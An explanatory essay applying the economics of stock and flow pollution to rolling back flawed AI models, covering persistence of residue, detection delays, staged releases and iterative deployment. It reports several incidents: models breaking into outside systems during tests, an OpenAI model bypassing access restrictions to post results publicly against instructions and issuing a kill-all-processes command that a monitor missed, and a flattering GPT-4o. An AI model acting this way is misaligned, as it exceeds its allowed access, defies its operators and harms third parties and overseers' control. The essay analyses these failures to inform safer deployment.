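# Stock and flow harms: what quickly withdrawing a flawed AI model does and does not fix

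## What are stock and flow harms, and what does a rollback undo?

Flow harm accrues while a flawed AI model runs and stops accruing when the model stops. Stock harm comes from the model's lasting effects and continues after the developer has withdrawn it. These effects are called the model's residue, and they include deleted files, insecure code, wrong entries in a register, and skills that people have lost. Companies often release a model knowing that some faults will only show up in use, and they count on withdrawing a bad version quickly. How much that helps depends on which kind of harm the bad version was doing.

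Suppose an update makes a coding assistant rude to the programmers who use it, and also makes it write database queries that let attackers inject commands. Five days later, the company notices and restores the old version. The rudeness ends that afternoon, but the rollback doesn't change the queries already in the programmers' own products. Those stay open to attack until somebody finds and rewrites them, which may never happen.

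The insecure code in this example is quite ordinary. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the assistant GitHub Copilot gave a Microsoft project code that built a database query directly from a user-supplied table name. The flaw remained for several weeks, until the maintainer rewrote that part of the program. Withdrawing Copilot in the meantime would not have removed it.

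### The terms come from pollution economics

Keeler, Spence and Zeckhauser (1972), in *The Optimal Control of Pollution*, asked whether each pollutant does its damage "as a stock or a flow", and noted that it is frequently both. Noise is their limiting case of a flow; it stops when the machine is turned off. Lead and mercury settle in soil, sediment and bodies, so closing the smelter stops new metal from arriving but doesn't remove what has already built up. *The Sustainability Standard*, a chapter of an environmental economics textbook, gives the example of the pesticide DDT, which Americans still carry in their body fat although the United States banned it in the early 1970s.

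DDT also shows why people let a harmful stock build up. Spraying it raised harvests, so each year's flow was useful, and the damage came from what accumulated. AI-written code is similar, since most of it is code that somebody wanted. In a footnote, Keeler and his co-authors report a distinction that is even closer to the AI case. Matthew Edel separated "contamination", where new damage depends on continued use of some piece of equipment, from "overdurability", where something costly to remove goes on doing damage after its owners have stopped using it.

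Economics courses were slow to cover the general case. Johnson (1995), in *The Economics Of Stock Pollutants*, still wrote that the traditional approach dealt only with damage from each period's flow and left out damage from the accumulated stock. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, similarly complains that AI governance treats withdrawing a system as a mere technical shutdown. His term "debris" is close to residue, though he is writing about institutions. The six kinds he lists are lost trust, responsibility that nobody owns, lost skill, contaminated records, workflows that still assume the missing system, and unremedied harm to identifiable people.

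A single rule covers the whole range from noise to lead. *Regulation Over Time*, another textbook chapter, writes it like this:

s(t) = βs(t−1) + e(t)

Here s(t) is the stock in period t, and e(t) is what the source adds during that period. The number β, between zero and one, is the share of the previous period's stock that remains. If β = 0, nothing carries over, and the pollutant is a pure flow. If β = 1, all of the stock carries over.

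Suppose a faulty model adds 100 units of something harmful each week, and its developer withdraws it after two weeks.

| Share that carries over (β) | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3, model gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 150 | 75 |
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 200 |

In the middle row, half of the first 100 units survive into week two and 100 new ones join them, making 150. In week three nothing new arrives and half of the 150 remain, leaving 75. The withdrawal set e(3) to zero in all three rows, so the values in the last column differ only because of β. If the damage in each week is proportional to the stock, total harm is proportional to the sum along the row, continued for as long as any stock remains.

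Persistence is how slowly a residue fades. It can be stated as β or as a half-life, the time it takes for half of the residue to go. A weekly β of 0.5 means a half-life of one week. At 0.9 the half-life is about six and a half weeks, and at 0.99 it is well over a year, so small differences in β near 1 change the half-life a great deal. In Keeler and colleagues' model of a pesticide like DDT, the more slowly the stock fades, the lower the level at which society should stop adding to it.

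### How a developer withdraws a hosted model

Many people use AI models that run on a provider's servers. Their program sends a request over the internet, and the model sends back a reply. According to *Conversation state*, a page in OpenAI's developer documentation, each request for text is "independent and stateless". A program can still hold a conversation by sending the earlier messages with each new one. This arrangement makes a hosted model easy to change, because whichever model is on the server when the next request arrives will answer it.

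The lightest change is a patch that leaves the model as it is and alters what surrounds it, often the system prompt, the standing instructions a company sends with every user's request. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes such a patch. On 16 April 2026, the company added a line telling Claude Code, its coding assistant, to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Combined with other prompt changes, the line made the assistant worse at coding. Anthropic removed it on 20 April, after a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Code that customers had accepted in those four days presumably stayed in their projects, since changing a prompt does not change code already written.

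A rollback goes further by replacing a deployed model with an earlier version or switching it off. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a patch followed quickly by a rollback. An update had made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, far too eager to please. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce the worst of this behavior, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours.

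Switching a model off is even simpler. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* states, "Requests to retired models fail." A host can prevent those failures by redirecting requests to another model. Databricks, which offers other firms' models through its own platform, set 19 November 2026 as the date it would start automatically redirecting requests for Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. That was a routine retirement in favour of a newer model, but the same method would work just as well for sending traffic back to an older one.

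All of these changes take effect at the next request. They do not affect replies that users have already read, files they have saved, or actions that other software has taken based on the model's output. The faulty model's replies can also influence the rest of an open conversation, because the replacement model receives them as input if the user's program sends the earlier messages again. Product-safety law distinguishes withdrawal, which stops the supply of a faulty product, from recall, which gets back the units already sold. A rollback only stops the supply, and it works only if the provider controls the servers. A developer cannot roll back copies of a model that people have downloaded.

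### Suffered harm stays suffered, and stocks can fade

Even for flow harm, a rollback only prevents more from accruing and does not undo what people have already suffered. A programmer who put up with five days of insults has still had five bad days. In the top row of the table, the harm added drops to zero in the third week, but the 200 units from the first two weeks remain. Making up for them would take repair, such as an apology, a refund or compensation.

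Stock harms are not always permanent, and some are fixed quickly. In the open-source program ArchiveBox, Liu and colleagues found a piece of AI-written code that hid every error, and the project fixed it within hours. In another project, Firecrawl, a reference to a variable that did not exist took 42 days to fix. A third flaw, a web request with no time limit that could leave a program waiting forever, dated from December 2024 and was still there at the time of the study, which runs into 2026. All three are stock harms because withdrawing the assistant would not have removed them.

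Although the same formula describes both DDT and insecure code, DDT breaks down by itself, however slowly. An insecure query stays until somebody corrects it, deletes it or rewrites the file for some other reason. Any persistence that researchers measure in software already reflects a good deal of this work, and β would be much closer to 1 in a project whose maintainers had stopped looking at the code. A short half-life in busy, popular projects is therefore poor evidence about neglected ones.

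### Four cases

What a rollback is worth depends on persistence and also on how the residue comes about.

A pure flow harm, such as rude or slow replies, ends when the rollback is complete and leaves almost no lasting damage. Completing the rollback a day earlier prevents a day of harm.

The lower rows of the table cover residue that builds up gradually. Insecure code accumulates this way, one accepted suggestion at a time, and so do wrongful decisions. Between 2013 and 2019, the Dutch tax administration used a self-learning algorithm to flag childcare benefit claims as possible fraud. Frimpong reports that a parliamentary inquiry concluded the administration had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, many of whom had to pay back tens of thousands of euros. Withdrawing the algorithm earlier would have reduced the number of families wrongly accused, but it would not have helped those the administration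 had already driven into debt.

Other residue comes from a single event. An AI agent, a model that acts on a computer by itself, might delete a company's only copy of a database in a few seconds. In the formula, e(t) is then zero in all periods but one. A rollback before the deletion prevents the loss, but a rollback afterward can only prevent a repeat.

Finally, some residue grows by itself after withdrawal. The textbook rule stops at β = 1, but Keeler and colleagues noted that in situations such as bacterial contamination the rate of decay may be negative, so that the stock increases with nobody adding to it. That corresponds to a β above 1. With β = 1.5, the faulty model from the table leaves 100 units in week one and 250 in week two. In week three, with the model gone, there are 375, and in week four more than 560. A malicious program that copies itself from machine to machine would behave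 like this. Errors in an organisation's database might too. Frimpong describes AI outputs that staff enter into an organisation's records, where they distort later classifications. Such errors grow only if bad records give rise to new ones faster than staff correct the old ones, and Frimpong describes the mechanism without measuring it. Where there is growth, an early rollback reduces the starting amount but does not stop the growth.

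One failure can fall under several of these headings at once, as the rude and careless coding assistant does.

### Doesn't every harm leave a trace?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still say that the distinction between stock and flow is arbitrary, because it depends on how long the observer chooses to watch. On this view, every flow harm has some lasting effect. The insulted programmer remembers the insult and may trust the product less for years, and lost trust is on Frimpong's own list of debris. Most harms also fade eventually, so over a long enough period hardly any would count as stocks.

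The sceptic is right about the labels, and pollution economists have the same trouble, classifying the same gases differently. Lieb (2004), in *The Environmental Kuznets Curve and Flow versus Stock Pollution*, reports that sulphur dioxide stays in the air for one to four days and nitrogen oxides for two to five. He grants that both are stock pollutants but treats them as flows because a few days are negligible in the long run. He still counts carbon dioxide, with a lifetime of about 125 years, as a stock pollutant. Phaneuf and Requate (2023), in *Accumulating Pollutants*, put sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides among the pollutants that accumulate.

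How long the gas stays in the air does not depend on how we label it. *On the foundation of a general theory of stocks* (Faber, Frank and colleagues, 2003) distinguishes the time scale on which someone studies a thing, which that person chooses, from the thing's duration, which is an objective property of it. For example, people call the weather unchanging if it holds for a few days, but they would call a river unstable if it moved its bed after every winter flood, even though the weather changes more often than such a river would.

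For AI failures, the choice of time scale is also less arbitrary than the sceptic suggests, because the exposure time, the period from release to completed rollback, is a natural yardstick. If the faulty model was live for five days, residual harm that fades within an hour can be treated as a flow, but harm with a half-life of a year cannot. For doubtful cases in between, it is better to state the half-life than to argue about whether the harm is a stock or a flow.

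This reply only works if someone can measure persistence, which is possible for code. Liu and colleagues collected about 302,600 changes that AI assistants had made to 6,299 public software projects. They ran automatic checkers on the code before and after each change, then checked whether each new flaw was still in the project's latest version. Of the 464,900 flaws they could follow, 22.7% were. The share was 21.3% for flaws less than three months old and 22.8% for those more than nine months old. If a single β described the fading, far fewer flaws should survive in the oldest group than in the youngest. It looks more as though developers remove most flaws early and roughly a fifth then remain, although the groups date from different months and may differ in other ways.

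The figures are rough, because the automatic check of whether a flaw had survived was right about 85% of the time in a sample the researchers reviewed by hand. Nearly nine in ten of the flaws were code smells, untidy code that makes a program harder to maintain, and only 4.7% were security issues, so the overall survival rate may not hold for the dangerous flaws.

The reply is weaker for residue in people and institutions, because hardly anyone has measured it. From 2014 to 2017, Amazon developed a recruiting tool that learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", and then abandoned it. Frimpong found no independently verified account of how the tool's scores affected recruiters' judgment afterwards. He proposes questions an auditor could ask any organisation that has withdrawn such a system, such as whether its records still contain the system's classifications and whether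 its staff could now do the task competently without it.

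## How much harm does a faster rollback prevent?

Suppose a developer takes T days after release to complete a rollback, and the faulty model causes f units of flow harm each day until then. The total flow harm is fT, so halving T halves it.

Stock harm takes a little more work. Say the model creates r units of residue a day, for instance r insecure database queries in its customers' programs, and each unit does g units of damage a day for as long as it lasts. The residue fades at a rate k, meaning that over any short time it disappears at a rate of k times whatever is left. This is the pollution rule from *Regulation Over Time* with very short periods, and the β for one day equals e^(−k). A unit of residue lasts 1/k days on average, so it does g/k units of damage over its lifetime. The model makes rT such units before it stops. With the flow harm added, this gives:

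total harm = fT + (gr/k)T

The formula is only an illustration, and the values of f, g, r and k below are invented. The value of k is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the half-life. A half-life of 30 days gives a k of about 0.023 a day and an average lifetime of about 43 days.

Much of this damage comes after the model has gone. On the day of the rollback, the amount of residue is (r/k)(1 − e^(−kT)). That is less than rT, because some of it has already faded. Each unit that remains still has g/k of damage ahead of it on average. Dividing the damage still to come by the whole of the stock harm gives the share that falls after withdrawal:

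(1 − e^(−kT)) / (kT)

For a four-day exposure, about 96% of the stock harm comes after the rollback if the half-life is 30 days, and 34% if it is one day. A count made on the afternoon of the rollback would therefore include less than a twentieth of the stock harm with the 30-day half-life and two-thirds with the one-day half-life. A faster rollback makes this early count even less complete, because more of the residue is still fresh when the model stops. With a one-day half-life, cutting the exposure from four days to one raises the share of harm that comes after the rollback from 34% to 72%.

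### What a day saved is worth

The table uses f = 100, r = 10 and g = 1, with rounded results.

| Half-life of the residue | Total harm, one day's exposure | Total harm, four days' exposure | Stock harm that falls after a four-day exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No residue | 100 | 400 | none |
| 1 day | 114 | 458 | 34% |
| 30 days | 533 | 2,131 | 96% |
| 1 year | 5,366 | 21,463 | over 99% |

Cutting the exposure from four days to one removes three-quarters of the harm in every row. That prevents 300 units of harm when there is no residue and about 16,100 when the residue has a half-life of a year. A faster rollback prevents more harm when the residue lasts longer, so it still matters when most of the damage comes after the rollback.

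A failure can do a lot of harm even if the model is withdrawn quickly. The one-day failure with year-long residue causes 5,366 units of harm, almost twelve times as much as the four-day failure with one-day residue. A company that restores the old model within a day can truthfully say that waiting would have been much worse. But how much harm the failure still did depends on g, r and k, which can't be inferred from the company's response time. A long half-life makes a fast rollback more valuable, but it also makes it less likely that the failure did little harm.

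The table also assumes that all the residue fades at the same rate. The survival figures from Liu and colleagues suggest that software flaws don't, since developers seem to remove most of them early while about a fifth remain. Suppose that 80% of a batch of flaws has a half-life of one week and the other 20% has a half-life of three years. Half of the batch is gone after about ten days. If every flaw had a ten-day half-life, the average flaw would last about 14 days. The actual average for this batch is about 324 days, and the longer-lived 20% causes over 97% of the harm. A developer who watched the flaws for two weeks and extrapolated would underestimate the stock harm by a factor of more than twenty.

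### When the harm is a single event

An agent that deletes a company's only database does not add residue day by day. Let λ be the rate at which such an event strikes while the faulty agent is running, and let L be the whole loss if it does, including everything the company suffers later for lack of the data. The chance of getting through T days without the event is e^(−λT), so the expected loss is:

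L(1 − e^(−λT))

With λ = 0.5 a day, the probability of losing the database is 86% over four days and 39% over one. If a thousand companies ran the same agent at that rate of risk, rolling it back after one day instead of four would prevent about 470 of them from losing a database, but about 390 would already have lost one.

The benefit of each day saved also varies. Shortening the response from four days to three lowers the probability only from 86% to 78%, whereas eliminating the last remaining day lowers it by 39 percentage points. When the risk is this high, a developer gains little by making a slow response slightly faster. For rare events, the reduction is almost proportional to the time saved, as in the formula for flow harm. With λ = 0.01 a day, shortening the response from four days to one lowers the probability from 3.9% to 1.0%.

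At the other extreme, the event comes so early that no realistic rollback could prevent it. Suppose the agent deletes the database the first time someone asks it to free up disk space, and somebody asks within ten minutes on average. A rollback completed one hour after release would come too late 99.8% of the time.

The formula also treats T as fixed independently of the event, so something other than the loss must reveal the fault. If a company first learns of the fault from its missing database, the rollback always comes after the loss, whatever λ is. The other 999 companies can still learn of the fault from that loss, and a fast rollback is then valuable to them.

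### When the residue grows

Residue that copies itself breaks the main formula, because a unit no longer has a finite lifetime damage of g/k. Let it grow at a rate m instead of fading. If the developer withdraws the model after T days and repair starts D days after that, the amount of residue when repair starts is:

(r/m)(e^(mT) − 1)e^(mD)

Suppose the model again makes ten units a day, and the residue doubles every week, so that m is about 0.099 a day. A developer who withdraws the model after one day leaves 10.5 units, and one who takes four days leaves about 49. If the faster developer starts repair six weeks after withdrawal, the 10.5 units will have doubled six times, to about 670. If the slower developer starts two weeks after withdrawal, the 49 units will have doubled twice, to about 200. The slower developer then has less than a third as much residue to repair.

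Delaying rollback by a day still does more harm than delaying repair by a day, because a running model keeps adding new units while the existing ones multiply. If the fast developer withdraws the model one day later, there are about 22 units, but if it starts repair one day later instead, there are fewer than 12. The growth continues after the rollback, though, so a long wait for repair can undo the benefit of a fast rollback. In this example, waiting about 16 days longer to start repair cancels the whole gain from withdrawing the model three days sooner. In the formula, repair adds to the decay rate, and the residue shrinks only if that addition is larger than m. Doubling eventually stops because a malicious program runs out of vulnerable machines or a database runs out of correct records, but by then most of the machines or records may already be affected.

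### Detection, decision and execution

Exposure time has three parts. The developer has to notice the fault, decide to withdraw the model, and carry out the rollback:

T = detection + decision + execution

Saving a day in detection, decision or execution prevents the same amount of harm, but the three stages rarely take similar amounts of time. If detection takes 30 days and the other two stages take one day each, an instant rollback shortens the exposure from 32 days to 31 and prevents about 3% of the harm. Halving the detection time prevents 47%.

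Software companies have long made this calculation for outages. *The Calculus of Service Availability*, an article on how Google plans for failures, works through the example of a service that should be available 99.99% of the time, which allows 53 minutes of outage a year. It reserves 26 minutes for failures in other systems on which the service depends. The remaining 27 have to cover one complete outage and three that each affect a fifth of the service. Together these are equivalent to 1.6 complete outages, so each of the four can last about 17 minutes. The article allots two minutes to detecting the outage, five to getting an engineer to look at it, and ten to fixing it.

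With those numbers, it makes sense to build a faster way to execute a rollback, because execution takes the longest. But an outage is easy to notice, and its harm is almost all flow harm when only the minutes of lost service are counted. A model that gives subtly bad answers is still running, so monitoring for outages may not detect the problem.

With AI models, detecting the harm has sometimes taken by far the longest. OpenAI did not realize for a week that one of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal evaluation, according to *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* (Stimson, 2026). SecurityWeek reported a longer delay at Anthropic. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic later scanned about 141,000 transcripts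 for such incidents and found three others, but this one was in a separate batch that the company only came across in August. Rolling back an early test version seven months later would presumably have prevented nothing. Detecting the break-in still mattered, because the victim could not repair the damage until someone noticed it.

Deciding to roll back can also be the slow step. Users quickly complained after Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort of its coding assistant on 4 March 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, but the company did not reverse the change until 7 April. Even in the GPT-4o case, where OpenAI reacted fast, it took two days of monitoring for the fault to become clear, about twice as long as the rollback took.

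Automatic monitors can make detection much faster for faults that someone has anticipated. *AIR* (2026) describes an incident-response system that runs inside an AI agent's action loop. The system checks for trouble after particular steps, contains the damage, and then writes a new rule to prevent a repeat. The paper contrasts its step-by-step timings with conventional security incidents, where detection and containment often take days to months. However, it measures detection time from when a rule is triggered, so it does not count the time a failure goes unnoticed because it matches no rule.

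Statistical monitoring works for faults that show up in numbers the company already collects. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how Netflix tests a new version of its software by giving it to a random group of users and comparing them with a control group on the old version. The method lets engineers check the results continuously without raising the rate of false alarms, as repeated ordinary significance tests would. It took about 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped videos from playing, and about 65 seconds to detect an increase in the time videos took to start. Netflix's older tests would have needed 30 minutes or more.

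What such a test needs is observations, and time matters only because observations take time to arrive. For a test that engineers run just once, Lindon and colleagues give the number required in each group as

n = 2 ln(4/α) / w²

where w is the margin of error on the difference between the two groups' distributions and α is the accepted chance of being wrong. For 99% confidence and a margin of five percentage points, each group needs about 4,800 observations. For a margin of one point it needs about 120,000, because a margin five times smaller takes 25 times the data. Continuous checking takes somewhat more. Netflix can collect this many quickly for common events, but the paper notes that tests take longer on rarely used devices.

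### Staged release

A staged release gives the new model to a small share of users first. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) describes Uber's method, which then widens access automatically and stops if important measurements get worse. In the main formula, giving a model to 1% of users divides both f and r by 100, so if the exposure time stays the same, total harm falls by 99%, including the harm that comes after withdrawal. Four days of exposure for 1% of users causes the same harm as about 58 minutes for everyone.

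*Canarying Releases*, Google's chapter on this practice, gives the example of a faulty version that fails 20% of requests. If that version gets 5% of the traffic, only 1% of all requests fail. The chapter points out that a 1% error rate may be hard to distinguish from background errors, so engineers have to track the new version's errors separately from the old one's. Tracking them properly can make faults easier to detect than in a full release, because engineers can compare the two versions over the same period.

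The calculation assumes, as Google states, that detection and rollback take about as long in a staged release as in a full one. That is reasonable for a fault that affects one request in five. Even if Netflix had collected its observations a hundred times more slowly, it would have found the playback bug in roughly 18 minutes instead of 11 seconds. The assumption is much less reasonable for a rare or subtle fault, which the developer may notice only after a certain number of cases.

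Suppose a fault would harm 1,000 people a day in a full release. The developer notices it after 500 cases and then needs two days to decide on a rollback and carry it out.

| Release | Days until noticed | Cases before noticing | Cases afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.5 | 500 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| 1% of users throughout | 50 | 500 | 20 | 520 |
| 1% for a week, then everyone | 7.4 | 500 | 2,000 | 2,500 |

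Staging reduces the harm after detection from 2,000 cases to 20. It does not reduce the harm before detection, because the fault has to harm 500 people before anyone notices it. The reduction is still valuable if the developer is slow to decide, and it makes a fast rollback much less important. If the developer could decide and roll back instantly, though, staging would prevent no cases, because all three releases would end with 500.

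The last row is the most worrying. In a week with 1% of users, the fault harms only 70 people, which is too few to notice, so the company gives the model to everyone. Apple's App Store offers developers a similar phased release, which widens over seven days on a fixed schedule. For a fault that takes 500 cases to notice, a schedule like that gives false reassurance. Staging can also fail because the company measures the wrong thing. OpenAI tried its flattering version of GPT-4o on a small number of users before releasing it, and those users seemed to like it.

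*Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) replaces the timetable with a budget for harm. The developer decides in advance the maximum acceptable total loss and the maximum acceptable chance of exceeding it. After each stage, the algorithm updates its estimate of the harm per user and chooses the largest next group that keeps the chance of exceeding the budget below that stage's limit. If the budget has probably run out, it sets the size of the next group to zero. With an overall limit of 5% split equally across five stages, each stage may carry a risk of about 1%. A stricter limit slows the release, which the paper treats as a drawback because most updates are presumably improvements that the remaining users have to wait for.

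This is a better idea than a timetable, but stock harm is a problem for it too. Li and colleagues define the cost of a stage as the difference the new version makes to the outcomes of the users who have it. If the residue has a half-life of 30 days and a stage lasts four days, less than a twentieth of the stock harm from that stage will have happened by its end. A developer who counted only the harm so far could stay within a budget of 1,000 units even though the stage would eventually cause more than 20,000. The theorem behind the algorithm allows other definitions of cost, so a developer could count each insecure query against the budget at its full expected damage, g/k, on the day the model writes it. That would require an estimate of k and someone to recognise that the query is insecure.

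For systems that process long jobs, such as video encoding, Google recommends that the trial stage last at least as long as one job. To catch stock harm, the stage would have to last until the damage shows. For an insecure query, that could be however long an attacker takes to find it, and few companies would hold a model at 1% of users for a year. Google also says in a footnote that its analysis "obviously does not cover the impact of incidents, such as a data leak", so the calculation was not meant for cases where one failed request does lasting damage.

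A small first group also reduces the chance of such an incident, as long as the risk is proportional to use. With 1% of the agents running, an overall λ of 0.5 a day becomes 0.005, and the probability of at least one disaster in four days falls from 86% to about 2%. But a small first group does not stop residue that spreads from reaching other users. Li and colleagues assume that one user's outcome does not depend on which version other users have, and a program that copies itself between machines violates that assumption.

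### What the formula leaves out

Damage often grows faster than the amount of residue, although the main formula treats the two as proportional. A maintainer can correct ten bad records between other tasks, but ten thousand may force an organisation to stop using the database. If damage is proportional to the square of the residue, and the half-life is 30 days, then cutting the exposure from four days to one reduces the stock harm to about a sixteenth, rather than the quarter the formula gives. Speed and staging are then worth more than the table shows. The existing stock also matters, because adding a few bad records does more damage to a database that already has many than to a clean one.

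A threshold is an extreme case of this. Suppose an appeals office can hear 200 cases before a backlog delays other people's appeals, and a faulty model makes 100 wrongful decisions a day. Completing the rollback within two days avoids the backlog. If the office has already fallen far behind by day ten, a rollback on day eleven instead of day twelve does little to reduce the backlog, but it still spares 100 people a wrongful decision.

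The formula also counts damage in ten years the same as damage today. Economists usually discount the future, and in *Regulation Over Time* the discount factor multiplies the persistence of the pollutant in every period, so discounting works exactly like faster decay. The textbook's example is a person who values $110 a year from now the same as $100 today. At that rate, discounting lowers lifetime damage by about 1% for residue with a 30-day half-life and by 12% for residue with a one-year half-life. For residue that never fades, it reduces the total from infinity to about ten and a half years of damage. Karp and Hoel (2001) describe the same parallel in research on pollution taxes and quotas, where slower decay and more concern for the future both "make stocks more important". The choice of rate hardly matters for short exposures and quickly fading residue, but it determines the total for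 permanent residue. According to the textbook, that choice is largely a judgment call.

Finally, the formula adds up harm without regard to who suffers it. Lindon and colleagues explain why this is a mistake even for a harm as mild as slow video. A delay that a viewer with a fast connection hardly notices may drive away a viewer whose connection is already slow. The average delay can also stay the same while the worst delays get longer. The researchers therefore compare the whole range of delays in the two groups.

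This also affects the equivalence between 1% of users for four days and everyone for 58 minutes, which holds only if harm to a person is proportional to the time that person spends with the model. Someone who is becoming deluded might suffer little harm from an hour with a chatbot that agrees with everything but serious harm from four days.

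## What does the case for iterative deployment assume about early failures?

Iterative deployment means releasing successive AI systems and correcting each one based on what its use reveals. OpenAI's reason for doing this is that some faults appear only when people use the model. Never releasing a faulty model would prevent all the harm from it, but would also leave those faults undiscovered.

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI says it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at all intellectual tasks, to arrive in a single jump. If that were right, earlier systems would teach developers little about AGI, and developers could only practice for it by treating weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need. OpenAI now expects the first AGI to be one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. On that view, developers make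 the next system safe by learning from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

The case for iterative deployment assumes that some mistakes are unavoidable and that it is better to make them while models are weak, even if those models do some harm. OpenAI doubts that anyone can predict every problem from theory, so some problems will appear only in use, whenever use begins. If a developer kept several generations of models to itself, the public would first meet those problems in a much more capable system, with no practice in dealing with weaker ones.

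OpenAI qualifies the case by calling lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also expects that some future models may be too risky for ordinary release. It might test those models in secure settings, limit them to trusted users, or release tools the models developed instead of the models themselves.

### Five premises

For early failures to be a cheap way to learn, five things have to be true:

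1. Use reveals faults that tests before release miss.
2. The developer notices these faults soon.
3. The developer can withdraw the model.
4. The harm done by then is small, and it ends with the withdrawal.
5. The lesson carries over to the next model.

The distinction between stock and flow harm affects only the fourth premise. A coding assistant's tests can miss rudeness as easily as insecure queries, and the company can switch off the assistant in either case. Slow detection is a serious problem for both kinds of harm.

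For flow harm, the fourth premise largely follows from the second and third, because a short exposure limits the total harm and the rollback stops it. The premise can fail for stock harm even if the developer acts quickly, because most of the damage from long-lasting residue comes after the rollback.

The lesson survives even where the harm does too. Once a company knows that its agent deletes databases, it can train the next agent not to, whether or not the customer ever gets the data back. Stock harm is therefore no objection to the claim that developers learn from use. It makes each lesson more expensive, and the people who pay are often not the ones who learn. (A few failures might be so bad that they allow no second try, in which case the lesson would be worthless.)

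### OpenAI pauses a model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a detailed example of the argument in practice. The company had built a general-purpose model that could work by itself for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. A limited number of OpenAI staff used the model under monitoring and saw it take unwanted actions that the company's tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access.

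One of these actions happened during an internal test based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI's model found a better training method. The company had told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions call for a public submission on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions, despite restrictions that were supposed to block outside access.

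During the pause, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained this model to do better. A new monitor reviews a task as a whole instead of one action at a time, and can stop the work and alert the user. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and reported in July 2026 that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

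This is good evidence for the first premise, since the tests missed behaviour that a small amount of use revealed. It is weaker evidence that the repairs worked. OpenAI doesn't say how many actions were caught or missed. The replay used situations from the deployment that led to the safeguards, and the company notes that the model would not necessarily misbehave again in each of them. One of the missed "low-severity" actions was a command to kill every process the model was allowed to kill on a machine. Apparently by luck, the command timed out before it ran and did no damage.

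The account also gives a reason for caution about the fifth premise, because experience with earlier models was a poor guide to the new one. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction and gone back to the user, but the new one often kept trying, so safeguards that checked single actions were no longer enough.

According to a footnote, OpenAI closed the GitHub submission quickly, but several contestants had already seen it and used the method in their own entries. Six successive world records, from 3,030 training steps down to 2,890, cite the closed submission. One came from Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that Prime Intellect was testing on the contest, which had read the submission and built on it.

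In this case, what stayed public was a good idea, which the other contestants presumably welcomed. But if the submission had contained a customer's private records, closing it would not have undone the disclosure either. The release was about as small as one can be, with few users, close monitoring and a quick response, and it still left something in public that OpenAI could not take back.

### The value of waiting

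If stock harm means that developers do more harm in learning from failures, a developer has to ask whether a lesson is worth the harm, and whether it could learn the same thing with less harm by waiting. Economists have worked on a similar question since the 1970s. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a natural area that nobody could restore afterwards, when more information about the consequences would arrive later.

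Suppose a dam would bring 10 units of net benefit in its first period. In the second period, it would have a 60% chance of bringing another 30 units and a 40% chance of doing 40 units of damage, which averages to a benefit of 2 units. A planner who ignores the chance to learn would build now, because building now is worth 12 units on average and building later is worth only 2. But a planner who waits will know by the second period whether the dam is a good one, and will build it only if it is. Waiting is then worth 60% of 30, or 18 units, which is more than the 12 from building now.

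The first planner undervalued waiting by 16 units, an amount economists call the quasi-option value. It does not always justify waiting. If the dam brought 20 units in its first period, building now would be worth 22 and waiting would be a mistake, even though the dam is permanent. Arrow and Fisher made the same point in a passage that *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) quotes in reply to a critic. Irreversibility reduces the benefits of going ahead, but the planner must still weigh those benefits against the costs.

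In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply this kind of reasoning to AI. In their model, every sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. Society doesn't know whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it more confident that none will come. If a disaster happens, some sectors that have adopted the technology cannot switch back.

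They find that adoption should be gradual. In their main example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster will ever come. If one does, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors using the technology cannot then switch back, and the damage in each is between one and five times its output. If the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it grows 1.8 points faster, full adoption should take almost 60 years, because the damage grows with the technology's capabilities.

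The paper cautions that its results depend on its assumptions, and the parameters are guesses. Still, its example weighs against treating a string of harmless early releases as a reason to hurry. In its model, harmless years do justify wider use, but each year also increases the harm a later disaster would do.

### Does the information come from time or from use?

In both the dam example and Acemoglu and Lensman's model, information arrives without anybody building or adopting anything. In 1984, Freeman and, separately, Miller and Lad pointed out that sometimes only development produces the information. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning. In their example, a company has to drill off the California coast to find out how much oil is there. They accepted that dependent learning strengthens the case for some development, but thought it was uncommon in cases of environmental damage.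 Biologists, for example, can study the medicinal properties of wild plants without anyone clearing the forest.

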